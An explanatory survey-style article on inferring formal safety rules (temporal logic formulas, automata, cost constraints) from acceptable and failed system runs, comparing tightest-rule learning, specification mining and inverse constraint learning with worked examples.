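# Learning safety rules from successful and failed runs: what negative examples add to demonstrations

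## Runs, safety rules and the two kinds of example

Programs, robots and AI agents often have to obey safety rules. For example, a maintenance script must not delete data before backing it up, and a robot arm must keep out of the space where people stand. Software can check a system against such a rule automatically, but only after someone has written the rule down exactly, which is slow and easy to get wrong. In their survey *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, Neider and Roy (2025) describe the shortage of exact written rules as a major bottleneck. One alternative is to infer the rule from records of what the system did. Some methods use only records of acceptable behaviour, while others also use records of failures and look for a rule that separates the two.

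### Runs and specifications

A run, or trace, is the sequence of events or states produced by one execution of a system. In formal work, a run is represented as a word, which is a string of symbols from a fixed finite alphabet. For example, if a maintenance script has three kinds of event, backup (b), delete (d) and read (r), the run "r b d" is a read, then a backup, then a delete.

The same description applies to an AI agent that acts by calling software tools. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that treats an agent's run as a finite trace of tool calls. In one case, from a driving-perception task, the agent estimated how the camera had moved and passed the estimate to the step that marks moving objects, without the validation that the rules required in between. The sequence of calls broke the rules, although each call looked harmless alone and the finished output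 passed its format check.

A specification defines exactly which runs the system may produce. It can be a formula, an automaton, a set of rules or a cost function. Li and colleagues compile theirs from existing documents. Learning from examples is meant for cases where no such document exists.

### What makes a rule a safety rule

Safety has a narrower meaning here than in everyday use. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) starts from the informal idea that some "bad thing", such as two processes entering a critical section at the same time, never happens. Its formal definition requires that the bad thing be irreparable. A set of executions is a safety property if every execution outside the set has a finite beginning that cannot be continued into any execution in the set. Such a beginning is called a bad prefix.

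Alpern and Schneider work with infinite executions and treat a program that halts as one that repeats its last state forever. Real records are finite, and for finite runs the definition is simpler. It requires every prefix of an allowed run to be allowed too. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, reached this condition by considering enforcement. A monitor that can stop a run has access only to the steps so far. If those steps break the policy, the monitor must reject them immediately, even if a later step would have corrected the violation, because the run might end there.

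The requirement that every delete has a read somewhere after it is a liveness property, not a safety property. Liveness is Alpern and Schneider's term for a requirement that every finite beginning can still go on to satisfy. The run "b d" violates the requirement, but adding a read gives "b d r", which satisfies it. Any violating run can be fixed this way, so no bad prefix exists. Adding a deadline turns such a requirement into a safety property. In Schneider's example of availability, "nobody waits for ever" is not a safety property, but "nobody waits longer than a fixed maximum" is, because nothing later in a run can undo a wait that has passed the maximum.

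The use of the term "safety" varies slightly. Li and colleagues list "response" rules, which have the delete-then-read shape, among their finite-trace safety patterns. Their monitor can't judge these rules until the run ends, so they are not safety rules by the prefix test.

### Formulas, automata and costs

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about order in time, and LTLf is its version for finite runs. A formula holds or fails at each position in a run, and the run satisfies the formula if it holds at the first position. Besides the usual "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨), a few operators do most of the work:

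- Next, X φ: there is a next event, and φ holds there. A weaker form, written N φ here, also holds at the last event, where nothing follows.
- Always, G φ: φ holds at this position and every later one.
- Until, φ U ψ: ψ holds now or at some later position, and φ holds at every position before that.
- Weak until, φ W ψ: the same, except that ψ may never come, provided φ then holds to the end of the run.

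*Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a catalogue of common types of rule from Specification Patterns, gives "S precedes P" as ¬P W S. The rule "no delete before the first backup" is therefore ¬d W b.

The choice of weak until matters because the stronger formula ¬d U b also requires that a backup eventually happens, so it rejects "r r", a run in which the script only reads and does nothing wrong. Alpern and Schneider use "until" as their example of a mixed property, part safety and part liveness, and prove that every property splits into two such parts. Strong next causes a similar problem. The formula X ¬d fails on "r", which has no second event, but holds on "r r", so the runs that satisfy it are not closed under prefixes. In *A first-order logic characterization of safety and co-safety languages*, Cimatti, Geatti and colleagues (2022) prove that a fragment of LTL with weak next and "release"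 (a close relative of weak until), but without strong next, expresses exactly the safety properties that LTL can express over finite runs.

Automata are a second way to write the same rules. A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has a finite set of states, including one start state and some accepting states, and a transition function that gives exactly one next state for each state and event. It accepts a run if the last event leaves it in an accepting state. The backup rule needs three states. The machine starts in "no backup yet", where a read changes nothing, a backup leads to "backed up" and a delete leads to "violated". No event leads out of "backed up" or "violated", and "violated" is the only rejecting state. In any DFA for a safety property, once a run reaches a rejecting state, no path leads back to an accepting one.

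*LTLf Synthesis Under Environment Specifications for Reachability and Safety Properties* (2023) restates the standard theorem that every LTLf formula has an equivalent DFA. Some DFAs have no equivalent LTLf formula, as Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) note in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*. For instance, a DFA can permit deletes only after an even number of reads, a rule that no LTLf formula can express. The language a learner uses therefore limits which rules it can find.

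In robotics, a run is usually a trajectory of positions and speeds, and the rule is a constraint that the trajectory must never enter a certain region of the state space. This is the simplest kind of safety property. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) gives the formula G ¬bad_state as an example, and any beginning of a run that contains a bad state is a bad prefix for it. Signal temporal logic (STL) applies the temporal operators to real-valued signals, so a formula can require a speed to stay below some limit for the next five seconds.

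A cost function expresses the same kind of rule with numbers. It assigns a cost to each state and action, and a run is acceptable if its total cost stays within a budget. If no step has a negative cost, the total never falls, so a run that goes over budget stays over, and its beginning up to that point is a bad prefix. If some steps had negative costs, a later step could bring the total back within budget, and the rule would no longer be a safety property.

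### Learning a rule from labelled runs

The learner receives a set P of acceptable runs, the positive examples, and a set N of runs that violate the unknown rule, the negative examples. A rule is consistent with the examples if it accepts every run in P and rejects every run in N. Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, state the problem in this form for LTL. They let either set be empty and require the learned formula to classify every example correctly, which most statistical machine learning does not.

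Suppose the true rule for the maintenance script is "no delete before the first backup", and the learner has three positive examples: "b d", "r b d" and "r r". Many candidate rules accept all three. The table shows whether four of them also accept two further runs, the negative example "r d" and the positive example "b r d".

| Candidate rule | Formula | Negative "r d" | Positive "b r d" |
|---|---|---|---|
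| Allow everything | true | allows it: refuted | allows it |
| No delete before the first backup | ¬d W b | forbids it | allows it |
| Every delete comes immediately after a backup | ¬d ∧ G(b ∨ N ¬d) | forbids it | forbids it: refuted |
| At most one delete | G(¬d ∨ N G ¬d) | allows it: refuted | allows it |

The negative example removes the first and last candidates, the extra positive example removes the third, and the true rule remains.

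Neither kind of example could have replaced the other here. The rule "allow everything" permits every run, so no acceptable run can contradict it. The rule that every delete must come immediately after a backup permits only deletes that have a backup before them, so it already forbids everything that the true rule forbids. Ruling it out therefore takes an acceptable run that it wrongly forbids, and no number of failed runs will do.

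So positive examples refute rules that are too strict and raise false alarms on acceptable runs, while negative examples refute rules that are too loose and let violations through. Trinity College's course notes *Version Space Search* describe a classic learning algorithm that follows the same principle, generalising its candidates on a positive example and specialising them on a negative one. A rule can also be too strict on some runs and too loose on others. "At most one delete" permits "r d", which it should forbid, and forbids "b d d", which it should permit, so a positive example like "b d d" would also have removed it.

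Under prefix closure, each label also determines the labels of other runs. Since "r r" is acceptable, its beginning "r" must be acceptable too, so the violation in "r d" must have happened at the delete. Locating the fault this way requires a positive example that shares the failed run's opening, because the negative label alone does not show where the violation occurred. Here the two runs differ in a single event, which makes "r d" a near miss. The negative label also applies to every longer run that begins with "r d".

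### Two trivial answers, and the need for a preference

The table makes the problem look easier than it is, because it starts from four candidates. Without a shortlist, two answers fit any set of positive examples, and both are useless. One is "allow everything". Roy and colleagues observe that it corresponds to a DFA with one state, or to the formula "true", so a learner that looks for the smallest rule will return it every time. The other is "allow exactly what was seen". A safety rule that allows a run must also allow its beginnings, so from "b d", "r b d" and "r r" this rule permits seven runs: those three, "b", "r", "r b" and the empty run. It forbids a second backup, a third read and everything else the script didn't do while it was being recorded.

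Negative examples do not remove this difficulty. They rule out "allow everything", but not the rule that forbids only the recorded failures. *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, part of an AI textbook on artint.info, identifies this as the loosest consistent rule when the learner may consider any rule. For the script, it would forbid "r d" and its continuations but permit a run that opens with a delete. At the other extreme, "allow exactly what was seen" remains consistent with any number of negative examples.

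Neider and Gavran describe a more elaborate method that fails in the same way. For each pair of a positive and a negative example, it finds the first event at which they differ, and it then joins these differences into one formula. For the script's four positives and one negative, the method yields b ∨ X b ∨ X r, which means that the first event is a backup, or the second is a backup or a read. This formula is consistent with all five examples, but it also permits "d b", in which the script deletes first and backs up afterwards.

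Rules consistent with the recorded runs can therefore disagree widely about other runs, so every method needs some way to choose between them. Neider and Gavran prefer the formula with the fewest distinct subformulas, and acknowledge that formulas with different meanings may tie. The last three rules in the table tie on size, at least as automata, since each needs exactly three states. Roy and colleagues set a maximum size, then look for a consistent rule within that limit whose set of allowed runs can't be narrowed by switching to another such rule. Other methods restrict the shape of the rule in advance, or assume that whoever produced the runs was doing the task well.

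What a set of examples can establish depends on that choice. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (2026) distinguishes whether a formula fits a sample from whether it is the only formula in some class that does. The five runs above are enough to single out the backup rule among the four in the table, but far from enough to single it out among all safety rules.

Researchers have taken three positions on where the missing information should come from. The first is that safe runs are enough if the learner prefers tight rules or makes an assumption about the demonstrator's goals. Safe runs may have to be enough, because collecting failures from medical devices or self-driving cars can injure people. The second is that the learner needs labelled failures, because only a violation can show that a rule is too loose. The third is that the learner can generate its own negative examples, or ask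 someone to judge a run, without waiting for the system to fail.

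## The case for safe runs alone: choose the tightest rule that fits

The argument for learning from safe runs alone begins with the difficulty of collecting failed ones. Failures of cars and medical devices can injure people, and Jha, Tiwari and colleagues (2017) point out in *TeLEx* that there is no easy way to provoke a car's violations safely. Roy and colleagues give another reason. Someone who has only a black-box copy of a system can run it and record what happens, but the recordings show only what the system can do, not what it cannot do. Bordais and Neider (2025) make the same point in *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting*.

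These reasons justify using different kinds of data. A careful driver's log contains acceptable runs, but a black box's log contains whatever runs the system can produce, including faulty ones. Faulty runs are fine for explaining the system, which is Roy and colleagues' stated aim. But a safety rule that must accept every recorded run must also accept the recorded faults. So someone has to confirm that the runs are acceptable, or the method has to rely on an assumption instead.

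### Common behaviour as correct behaviour

*Specification Mining* (Ammons, Bodik and Larus, 2002), an early work on inferring rules for software, assumed that "common behavior is correct behavior". Its tool recorded working programs' calls to library functions and summarised the frequent patterns as state machines. It could learn, for example, that a program may read from a network socket only after accepting it from another socket that was already listening. The recordings could contain bugs, because the tool learned a probabilistic language and kept only its high-probability core as the rule, to exclude rare mistakes. An expert then examined and refined the result.

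Frequency alone turned out to be a poor guide, because many calls, such as one print call after another, often occur in sequence without any rule requiring it. In *Specification Mining with Few False Positives*, Le Goues and Weimer (2009) blamed the many false rules on tools that give every trace equal weight. They looked for rules of the form "after a, the program must call b", such as calling close after open. The mining literature calls these safety rules, though they fail the prefix test. They took their traces from paths through the source code and weighted them by signs of care, such as how readable the code was, how recently someone had changed it and whether a programmer had copied it from elsewhere. The most informative sign was how often the program was likely to execute the path. The share of a project's changes made by the last person to edit the code had no measurable effect.

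They compared two versions of their miner with two earlier miners on seven Java programs totaling about 866,000 lines. In the table, a "violation" is a method that breaks one of the valid rules.

| Miner | Valid rules | False rules | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by frequency (ECC) | 13 | 2,508 | 50 |
| Weimer's earlier miner (WN) | 68 | 567 | 426 |
| Trust-weighted, normal setting | 49 | 107 | 740 |
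| Trust-weighted, precise setting | 20 | 1 | 265 |

Discarding weak evidence helped even the earlier WN miner, which found the same valid rules, on average, from only the most trustworthy 60% of the traces. Le Goues and Weimer still used negative information, but it came from labels on rules instead of runs. They set their weights by linear regression on rules that people had already marked as valid or invalid.

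### The tightest automaton of limited size

Avellaneda and Petrenko (2019), in *Inferring DFA without Negative Examples*, replaced frequency with a logical criterion. Because Gold had proved in 1967 that positive examples alone cannot identify an arbitrary DFA, they capped the number of states and, among the remaining automata, preferred one that allows as little as possible. Few others have worked on learning from positive examples alone. Only two of the twelve entries in Neider and Roy's comparison of LTL learning methods use only positive examples.

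Roy and colleagues adopt this criterion. Given a set P of acceptable runs and a number n, they look for a DFA that accepts all of P and has at most n states, such that no other DFA meeting those two conditions allows a strict subset of the runs it allows. This last requirement, language minimality, rules out a DFA that allows everything, while a low enough cap on states rules out one that allows only the runs in P. An automaton with too few states to memorise P has to send different histories to the same state and treat their futures alike, which makes it generalise. Minimality keeps that generalisation as small as the cap permits.

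Their algorithm for DFAs relies on a SAT solver, a program that either finds true/false values that satisfy a Boolean formula or proves that none exist. It works like this:

1. Start with the automaton that accepts everything.
2. Write a Boolean formula that describes an automaton with at most n states that accepts P and is strictly tighter than the current one.
3. Run the solver. If it finds a solution, build the automaton from it, make that the current one and go back to step 2.
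4. If no solution exists, return the current automaton.

The formula in step 2 has four parts. One makes the new automaton deterministic, and another requires each recorded run to end in an accepting state.

The third part ensures that the new automaton allows nothing that the current one forbids. It marks every pair of states that the two automata can reach on the same run. If the current automaton's state in a marked pair is rejecting, the new one's must be too. The fourth part makes the new automaton strictly tighter by requiring a run of at most n² events that the current automaton accepts and the new one rejects. That length is enough because a longer run would visit some pair of states twice, and cutting out the loop leaves a shorter run with the same result. Bordais and Neider give the exact limit, 2n − 2. The procedure must stop because there are finitely many automata of this size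 and each step moves to a strictly tighter one.

Avellaneda and Petrenko's own algorithm pursues the same goal by making up negative examples. It starts with none and finds an automaton consistent with the examples so far. When a candidate turns out not to be minimal, the algorithm adds to the negative set a run that shows this, then searches again. Many of the candidates are no tighter than the one before, and Roy and colleagues set out to remove this wasted work.

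The experiments compared both algorithms on 28 random DFAs with 2 to 10 states, using 1,000 accepted runs from each. The new algorithm needed on average 0.14 times as many iterations, which the paper's introduction rounds to a tenth. But it took 1.09 times as long, so each iteration must have taken several times longer.

The best known bound on the number of steps is exponential in n, but when Bordais and Neider reran the algorithm on the same 28 samples, it took about 20 steps at worst. They also propose choosing an automaton that allows the fewest runs of up to 2n − 2 events. Such an automaton is always language-minimal. Deciding whether a given count is achievable is NP-complete, so a fast general method is unlikely. This is the first complexity result for learning DFAs from positive examples, but it applies only to the counting version, and finding some language-minimal automaton may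 be easier. In practice, their exact algorithm was much slower than Roy and colleagues'.

### Tight formulas

Tightness is harder to check for LTLf formulas because the limit on the length of a separating run rises from n² to 2^(2^(n+1)), which is 65,536 events for a formula of size 3. Roy and colleagues therefore use a mixed method that keeps a current formula, initially "true", and a set of negative examples, initially empty. At each step, a solver looks for a formula within the size limit that holds on all of P, fails on every negative example and fails on at least one run that the current formula allows. If the new formula also forbids every run that the current one forbids, it is tighter and replaces it. If not, the algorithm must find a run that the new formula allows and the current one forbids, and add it to the negative examples to rule the new formula out.

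These negative examples are runs that nobody saw fail, and some may be acceptable. The algorithm derives them from the preference for tight rules, so they contain no information about the system beyond what was in P.

Roy and colleagues compared the mixed method with one guided entirely by such counterexamples. They generated 10,000 satisfying runs from each of 12 common LTL patterns. The mixed method was 174% faster on average and 261% faster on data from a simulated drone, or roughly three times as fast overall. To reach these speeds, they limited separating runs to at most eight events, which gives up the guarantee that the result is minimal.

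More importantly, the learned formula was at least as strict as the true one in 5 of 12 cases for the mixed method and 3 of 12 for the other. In the other seven cases, the mixed method returned a formula that allows some run the true formula forbids. A monitor built on such a formula would miss violations, even though the learner had 10,000 examples and a preference for strictness. The size limit explains some of this. One of the 12 patterns, as written, has 17 distinct subformulas and the limit was 10, so the learner could not have returned it.

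The drone formulas raise a different doubt, because they may describe how the drone happened to fly rather than what safety requires. One means that the drone either always glides or never does, and another means that every change in yaw comes with a change in roll. Both fit the recorded flights, but a flight that starts under power and ends in a glide would break the gliding rule, and it might be an ordinary landing. Choosing the tightest rule doesn't resolve this doubt, because tightness only measures how closely a rule follows the data.

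### Tight thresholds

For speeds, angles and other real-valued signals, Jha and colleagues assume that an engineer knows the shape of the rule. The engineer writes an STL template with some numbers left blank, and TeLEx fills them in. In their example, a car slows down for a turn. The template requires that whenever the steering angle reaches 0.2, the speed falls to α or below within six seconds. In the sample trace, the angle reaches 0.2 at second 2 and the speed has dropped from 14 to 8 by second 8, so the tight value of α is 8.

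The usual score for an STL formula is its robustness, which is how far the signals are from the point where the formula would change from true to false. Maximising robustness is wrong here because it is 0 at α = 8, 2 at α = 10 and 992 at α = 1000, so a learner would choose a limit that no car could break. Minimising its absolute value would be better, but that function has a sharp corner at the optimum, and a small error could leave a limit that the recorded run violates.

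TeLEx replaces robustness r with a smooth score that peaks just inside the boundary:

score(r) = 1 / (r + e^(−βr)) − e^(−r)

The parameter β controls how sharp the peak is and how close it lies to the boundary. The worked example below uses β = 10 and omits a constant factor for the fixed six-second window.

| α | Robustness r | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 | −0.1 | −0.72 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 8.24 | 0.24 | 2.24 (the peak) |
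| 10 | 2 | 0.36 |
| 1000 | 992 | 0.001 |

The score is negative exactly when the run violates the formula, so a learner that maximises it ends up slightly above 8. The learner handles unknown time limits similarly, favouring long windows for "always" and short ones for "eventually". Because the score is smooth, gradient methods can optimise it, and in a synthetic test they were 30 to 100 times faster than a gradient-free method.

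TeLEx used 221 seconds of real driving data from Udacity to fill in a speed limit for significant turns. It returned 22.01, almost exactly the highest speed the car reached in such a turn. This limit is weak evidence of the speed at which the turn becomes dangerous, and a driver who took the next bend at 23 would set off the alarm.

The result also depends heavily on the template. Grover, Gupta and Křetínský (2026), in *Logic of Fuzzy Paths*, object that finding the right template takes a domain expert, and that methods without templates tend to produce clumsy stacks of boxes around the data. They replace the hard boundary with a logic that represents a manoeuvre by its average path and the spread around it at each moment, so a 40-centimetre deviation can count heavily in a narrow passage and hardly at all in a wide one. This suits preferences better than prohibitions, and they grant that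 STL works reasonably well for hard safety limits.

### The tightest rule for the backup script

The maintenance script from the previous section illustrates the tightest-rule principle on a few runs. The acceptable runs are "b d", "r b d" and "r r", and the true rule is that no delete comes before the first backup. If the learner considers only safety rules given by automata with at most three states, the size of the true rule, then checking all of these automata gives three tightest rules, none of which contains another.

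| Tightest rule | The violation "r d" | An acceptable run it forbids | Runs of up to four events allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired: a delete must directly follow a backup, and only a delete may follow a backup | forbids it | "b r d" | 19 |
| Single backup: reads, then one backup, then only deletes | forbids it | "b d r" | 15 |
| Delete last: nothing may follow a delete | allows it | "b d r" | 46 |

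The true rule, which allows 63 runs of up to four events, is not among the answers. The algorithm might well find it while tightening from "allow everything", but would then discard it because the paired rule accepts the same three runs and is tighter. Which of the three answers it returns depends on the solutions the solver happens to find. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that several minimal answers can exist and accept any one of them. Here that choice determines whether the monitor catches a script that deletes without a backup.

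Using Bordais and Neider's count, the learner would choose the single-backup rule, which forbids the violation but also 48 of the 63 acceptable runs. More data helps only gradually. If the learner also sees "b r d", the paired rule loosens to "backups and deletes alternate, starting with a backup", and the single-backup rule begins to allow reads after the backup. These two rules now tie, with each allowing 31 runs. The delete-last rule still fits without changes and still permits "r d".

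The size limit matters just as much, and a person has to choose it. With the three original runs and a limit of two states, the only safety rule left is "allow everything". With a limit of five, the rule is "allow exactly what was seen", meaning the three runs and their beginnings. The useful limits lie between two and five, and the acceptable runs don't show which is right. Avellaneda and Petrenko accurately describe the limit as setting the degree of approximation, but an engineer who does not know the rule will rarely know how many states it needs.

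### Whether a false alarm is the cheaper error

A tight rule may raise a false alarm on any acceptable behaviour missing from the data. Defenders of tight rules can reply that false alarms are the better kind of error. A false alarm pauses the run and takes someone's attention, while a missed violation can mean a deleted database or an injury, and by the definition of a safety rule nothing later in the run can undo the violation. False alarms are also easier to correct, because a person can review the stopped run, find it acceptable and add it to P, which makes the next rule looser. Nobody learns of a missed violation until someone notices the damage.

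The reply has force, but users' attention is limited. Le Goues and Weimer observe that users are often unwilling to read long lists of tool output, and people who dismiss most alarms unread will dismiss the real one too. How serious this problem is depends on how varied the system's behaviour is. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, found surprisingly little variety in AI agents built on language models. Their automata allow any sequence in which each step directly followed the previous one somewhere in the data, except for some transitions seen only once. Across twelve data sets, the automata had 7 to 43 states and could replay almost all of the steps in runs not used to build them. On the data sets tested, they still rejected at least 99.9% of real runs whose steps had been shuffled.

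These automata raise few false alarms, but they are not safety rules. Cho and colleagues want to describe what agents do, so they include failed runs among their examples, and the automata permit the recorded failures. Any method in this section would have the same problem if a failed run were included by mistake. If one "r d" is among the script's acceptable runs, no rule consistent with those runs can forbid it, however tight. Voting by frequency, as Ammons, Bodik and Larus proposed, offers some protection against such mistakes.

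The reply also rests on the assumption that a tight rule can be too strict but never too loose. This is nearly true for a single threshold. If the template is right and all the recorded runs are acceptable, the true limit must allow every recorded value, so the learned limit can be too loose only by TeLEx's small margin. The assumption fails for automata with a limited number of states, as the delete-last rule shows.

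A monitor that enforced all of the tightest rules together would never miss a violation, provided the true rule fits within the size limit. In that case, the true rule must permit every run that at least one of the tightest rules permits. For the script, the monitor would permit only any number of reads, optionally followed by one backup, which could be followed directly by one delete. That covers 12 of the 63 acceptable runs of up to four events, and the other 51 would raise false alarms. Building the monitor would also require finding every minimal automaton, which Roy and colleagues leave to future work.

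## The case for safe runs alone: reason from the demonstrator's goals

Knowing what the demonstrator wanted adds information to the recorded runs, which a preference for tight rules does not. Suppose the maintenance script's job is to free disk space as quickly as possible, and every event takes a minute. The run "d" would finish in one minute, yet the script always runs "b d", which takes two. If its programmer could have halved the time and never did, some rule probably forbids "d". This evidence requires no failed runs, and it counts against "allow everything" and the delete-last rule from the previous section, because both permit "d".

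*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the argument with two bridges. An agent earns more reward the sooner it reaches its goal, and the lower bridge is the shorter way. In the real world a lion occupies that bridge, so the expert takes the upper one. An agent trained in a simulator without the lion takes the lower one. A learner that compares the two routes can conclude that the lower bridge is off limits without knowing why. The lower route is an implied negative example, but it is weaker evidence than a recorded failure because the expert may have had some other reason for the detour.

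Researchers call this inverse constraint learning. The name comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which they use an agent's behaviour to infer its reward, the numerical score it is trying to maximise. In inverse constraint learning, they usually take the reward as known and infer what the agent may not do.

### How a constraint changes the likelihood of the demonstrations

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the argument into a calculation. They assume that the demonstrator usually picks high-scoring runs but not always the best one. Under a constraint C, the probability of a run with reward R is

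P(run | C) = e^(βR) / Z(C) if C allows the run, and 0 if it does not.

Z(C) is the sum of e^(βR) over all the runs that C allows, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter β describes the demonstrator's skill. At β = 0 the demonstrator picks among the allowed runs at random, and as β grows the demonstrator comes closer to always choosing the allowed run with the highest R. The formula is exact only when every action has a predictable outcome.

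If no constraint is more plausible than another in advance, the best guess is the one that makes the demonstrations most likely. A constraint that forbids a demonstrated run reduces the likelihood to zero. One that forbids only undemonstrated runs lowers Z but leaves the demonstrations' rewards unchanged, so each demonstration becomes more likely. With N independent demonstrations, the likelihood rises by a factor of (Z before / Z after)^N.

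Suppose ten possible runs have equal rewards and we have five independent demonstrations. A constraint that removes four undemonstrated runs reduces Z to six tenths of its former value, so the likelihood rises by a factor of (10/6)^5, or about 12.9. Equivalently, without the constraint, all five demonstrations would miss those four runs by chance only about once in 12.9 attempts.

The evidence is stronger when the avoided run was more attractive. We add an eleventh run, again undemonstrated, to the original ten and set β to 1. The table shows how much the likelihood of the five demonstrations rises if a constraint forbids only that run.

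| Reward of the eleventh run, compared with the others | Rise in likelihood |
|---|---|
| 3 higher | 246 times |
| Equal | 1.6 times |
| 3 lower | 1.03 times |

Maximizing likelihood alone still produces a useless rule. If the five demonstrations cover only three different runs, forbidding the other seven of the original ten raises the likelihood by a factor of (10/3)^5, or about 412, far more than the modest constraint did. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that a learner free to forbid any combination of states and actions will always forbid everything it did not see. This is the "allow exactly what was seen" rule again, so a learner that knows the goal still needs a preference among rules.

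One remedy is to charge for each constraint. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents the objective with a penalty on the size of the constraint set. Scobee and Sastry get a similar effect by adding constraints one at a time:

1. Start with no constraints.
2. List the single states, actions or features that no demonstration contains. For each, calculate how often an agent under the current constraints would run into it.
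3. Forbid the one that the agent would meet most often.
4. Check how much closer the predicted runs have come to the demonstrated ones. If the improvement is below a chosen threshold, discard the last constraint and stop. Otherwise return to step 2.

The procedure may not find the best set of constraints, but the set it chooses always rules out at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size. The threshold matters more in practice, because a low threshold admits constraints that barely improve the fit. In a simulated grid with fewer than ten demonstrations, a very low threshold made the predictions match the data closely but produced many false constraints.

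Scobee and Sastry also tried the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle. They first recorded people crossing the empty space and inferred the reward from those walks, so they did not have to guess what the walkers wanted. The method found the obstacle in the middle of the floor. It left some of the obstacle's squares unmarked, because marking the others already made visits to these unlikely, and it wrongly marked three squares elsewhere.

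### Inverse constrained reinforcement learning

Checking every state one by one is impossible for a robot whose state consists of 113 numbers. Anwar and colleagues therefore train a neural network that gives each pair of state and action a value between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). They alternate between this network and a policy, which is the agent's rule for choosing actions:

1. Train a policy to earn as much reward as it can while almost never taking steps that the network currently forbids.
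2. Sample runs from that policy.
3. Adjust the network so that it is more permissive about the demonstrated steps and stricter about the policy's steps. Where the two coincide, the adjustments cancel out.
4. Repeat until the policy behaves like the demonstrator.

If the policy takes the lower bridge, step 3 makes the network stricter about that bridge, and the next policy has to find another route. An extra term in the training pushes the network towards allowing everything, so that it forbids only as much as is needed to explain the data. Like Avellaneda and Petrenko's algorithm, the loop generates negative examples, but it derives them from the known reward.

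The network evaluates each step without regard to earlier ones, so it could learn the backup rule only if the state recorded whether a backup had already happened.

Anwar and colleagues tested the loop on two simulated robots that can move backwards more easily than forwards, and forbade them to go far backwards. Both the loop and a variant of a standard imitation method matched the expert's reward and respected the limit. Their results differed only when two other robots had to obey the learned constraints. One was a simple point-shaped robot with a different task, and the other had two disabled legs. Only the loop's constraints let both reach expert-level reward. The imitation method's constraints forbade too much, so robots under them committed no violations but earned less than robots trained with no constraint.

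### Reasoning from small changes to a run

Optimal control allows the inference without training a new policy in every round. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, sampled complete trajectories that had a lower cost than the demonstrated ones and treated them as unsafe. Later methods instead test whether a small change to the demonstration would have lowered its cost. If so, and the demonstrator was optimising, a constraint must block that change.

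The tool for this is a set of equations called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at any local optimum of a well-behaved constrained problem. Suppose the demonstrator chooses x to minimise a known cost c(x), subject to a constraint g(x, θ) ≤ 0 whose parameter θ is unknown. The conditions are:

- g(x, θ) ≤ 0, so x obeys the constraint.
- λ ≥ 0, where λ measures how hard the constraint pushes against the demonstrator's wishes.
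- λ · g(x, θ) = 0, so the constraint pushes only if x lies exactly on its boundary.
- ∇c(x) + λ∇g(x, θ) = 0, so the push exactly balances the remaining wish to reduce the cost.

The learner knows x and solves for θ and λ. For example, suppose a driver wants to travel at 30 and has the cost (v − 30)², under an unknown speed limit θ, so that g = v − θ. If the driver travels at 20, the slope of the cost is −20 and the last condition gives λ = 20. Since λ is not zero, v must equal θ, so the limit is exactly 20. If the driver instead wants to travel at 15 and does so, the slope and λ are both zero, and any limit of 15 or more fits.

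TeLEx would set the limit just above the observed speed in both cases, while the KKT method sets it there only when the driver evidently wanted to go faster. In *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) similarly suggest that tightness may not be the most informative criterion if the demonstrator is pursuing a goal.

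The method also extends to LTL formulas for tasks with several stages, such as a robot barista that must fill a cup, then grasp it, then deliver it without tipping it. The KKT conditions determine the regions that the formula mentions, such as the set of safe cup angles. The demonstrator's larger choices, such as the order of the stages, determine the formula's logical structure. Under mild assumptions, the search returns the shortest formula consistent with the demonstrations. It needs no examples of spilled drinks. Because real demonstrations are rarely perfect, the method can also allow small violations of the last two KKT conditions and look for the θ that minimizes them.

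These calculations need equations for how the system moves. The reinforcement-learning loop doesn't, but its policies have to explore and may break the constraint while doing so. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, describe this trade-off and try to avoid it by generating better-scoring runs from a learned model of the system. Their approach is one of the methods that make their own negative examples.

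### Several tasks under one constraint

Demonstrations of a single task leave most of the state space unvisited, and they don't show whether the demonstrator avoided a state or had no reason to go there. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) explains why the loop tends to forbid both kinds of state. Training usually rewards the policy for some randomness, so it visits every reachable state now and then. The constraint learner can then separate the policy from the expert most sharply by forbidding every state the expert did not visit.

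Kim and colleagues solve this by using demonstrations of several tasks that share one constraint. For example, a kitchen robot should not break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. They train one policy per task and look for the single constraint that best separates all the policies from all the experts. If an expert on any task passes through a place, that is evidence that the constraint should allow that place on every task.

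They tested the idea with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, where it could walk through walls but incurred a penalty for doing so. The learner received demonstrations of ten routes and had to work out where the walls were. From one route, it inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning a constraint from each route separately and combining the ten did not work either. Learning one constraint from all ten routes together approximately recovered the maze.

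Kim and colleagues prove that, if the true constraint is among those the learner considers, the single-task loop can produce a policy that earns at least as much as the expert and violates the true constraint no more than the expert does, apart from an error that shrinks with more rounds. For several tasks, they prove a similar result that holds on average over new tasks from the same source. Neither result guarantees that the learner recovers the constraint itself. Their sufficient condition for that is much more demanding. It requires as many suitably different optimal experts as there are pairs of state and action, or 400 for a grid of 100 squares and four moves.

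### A guarantee without a known reward

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption that the learner knows what each demonstrator wanted. The paper describes a policy by features such as speed, distance from other cars and departures from the road, each added up over a run, with later steps counting less, and then averaged across runs. It assumes every safety cost is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights and an unknown limit on the average total.

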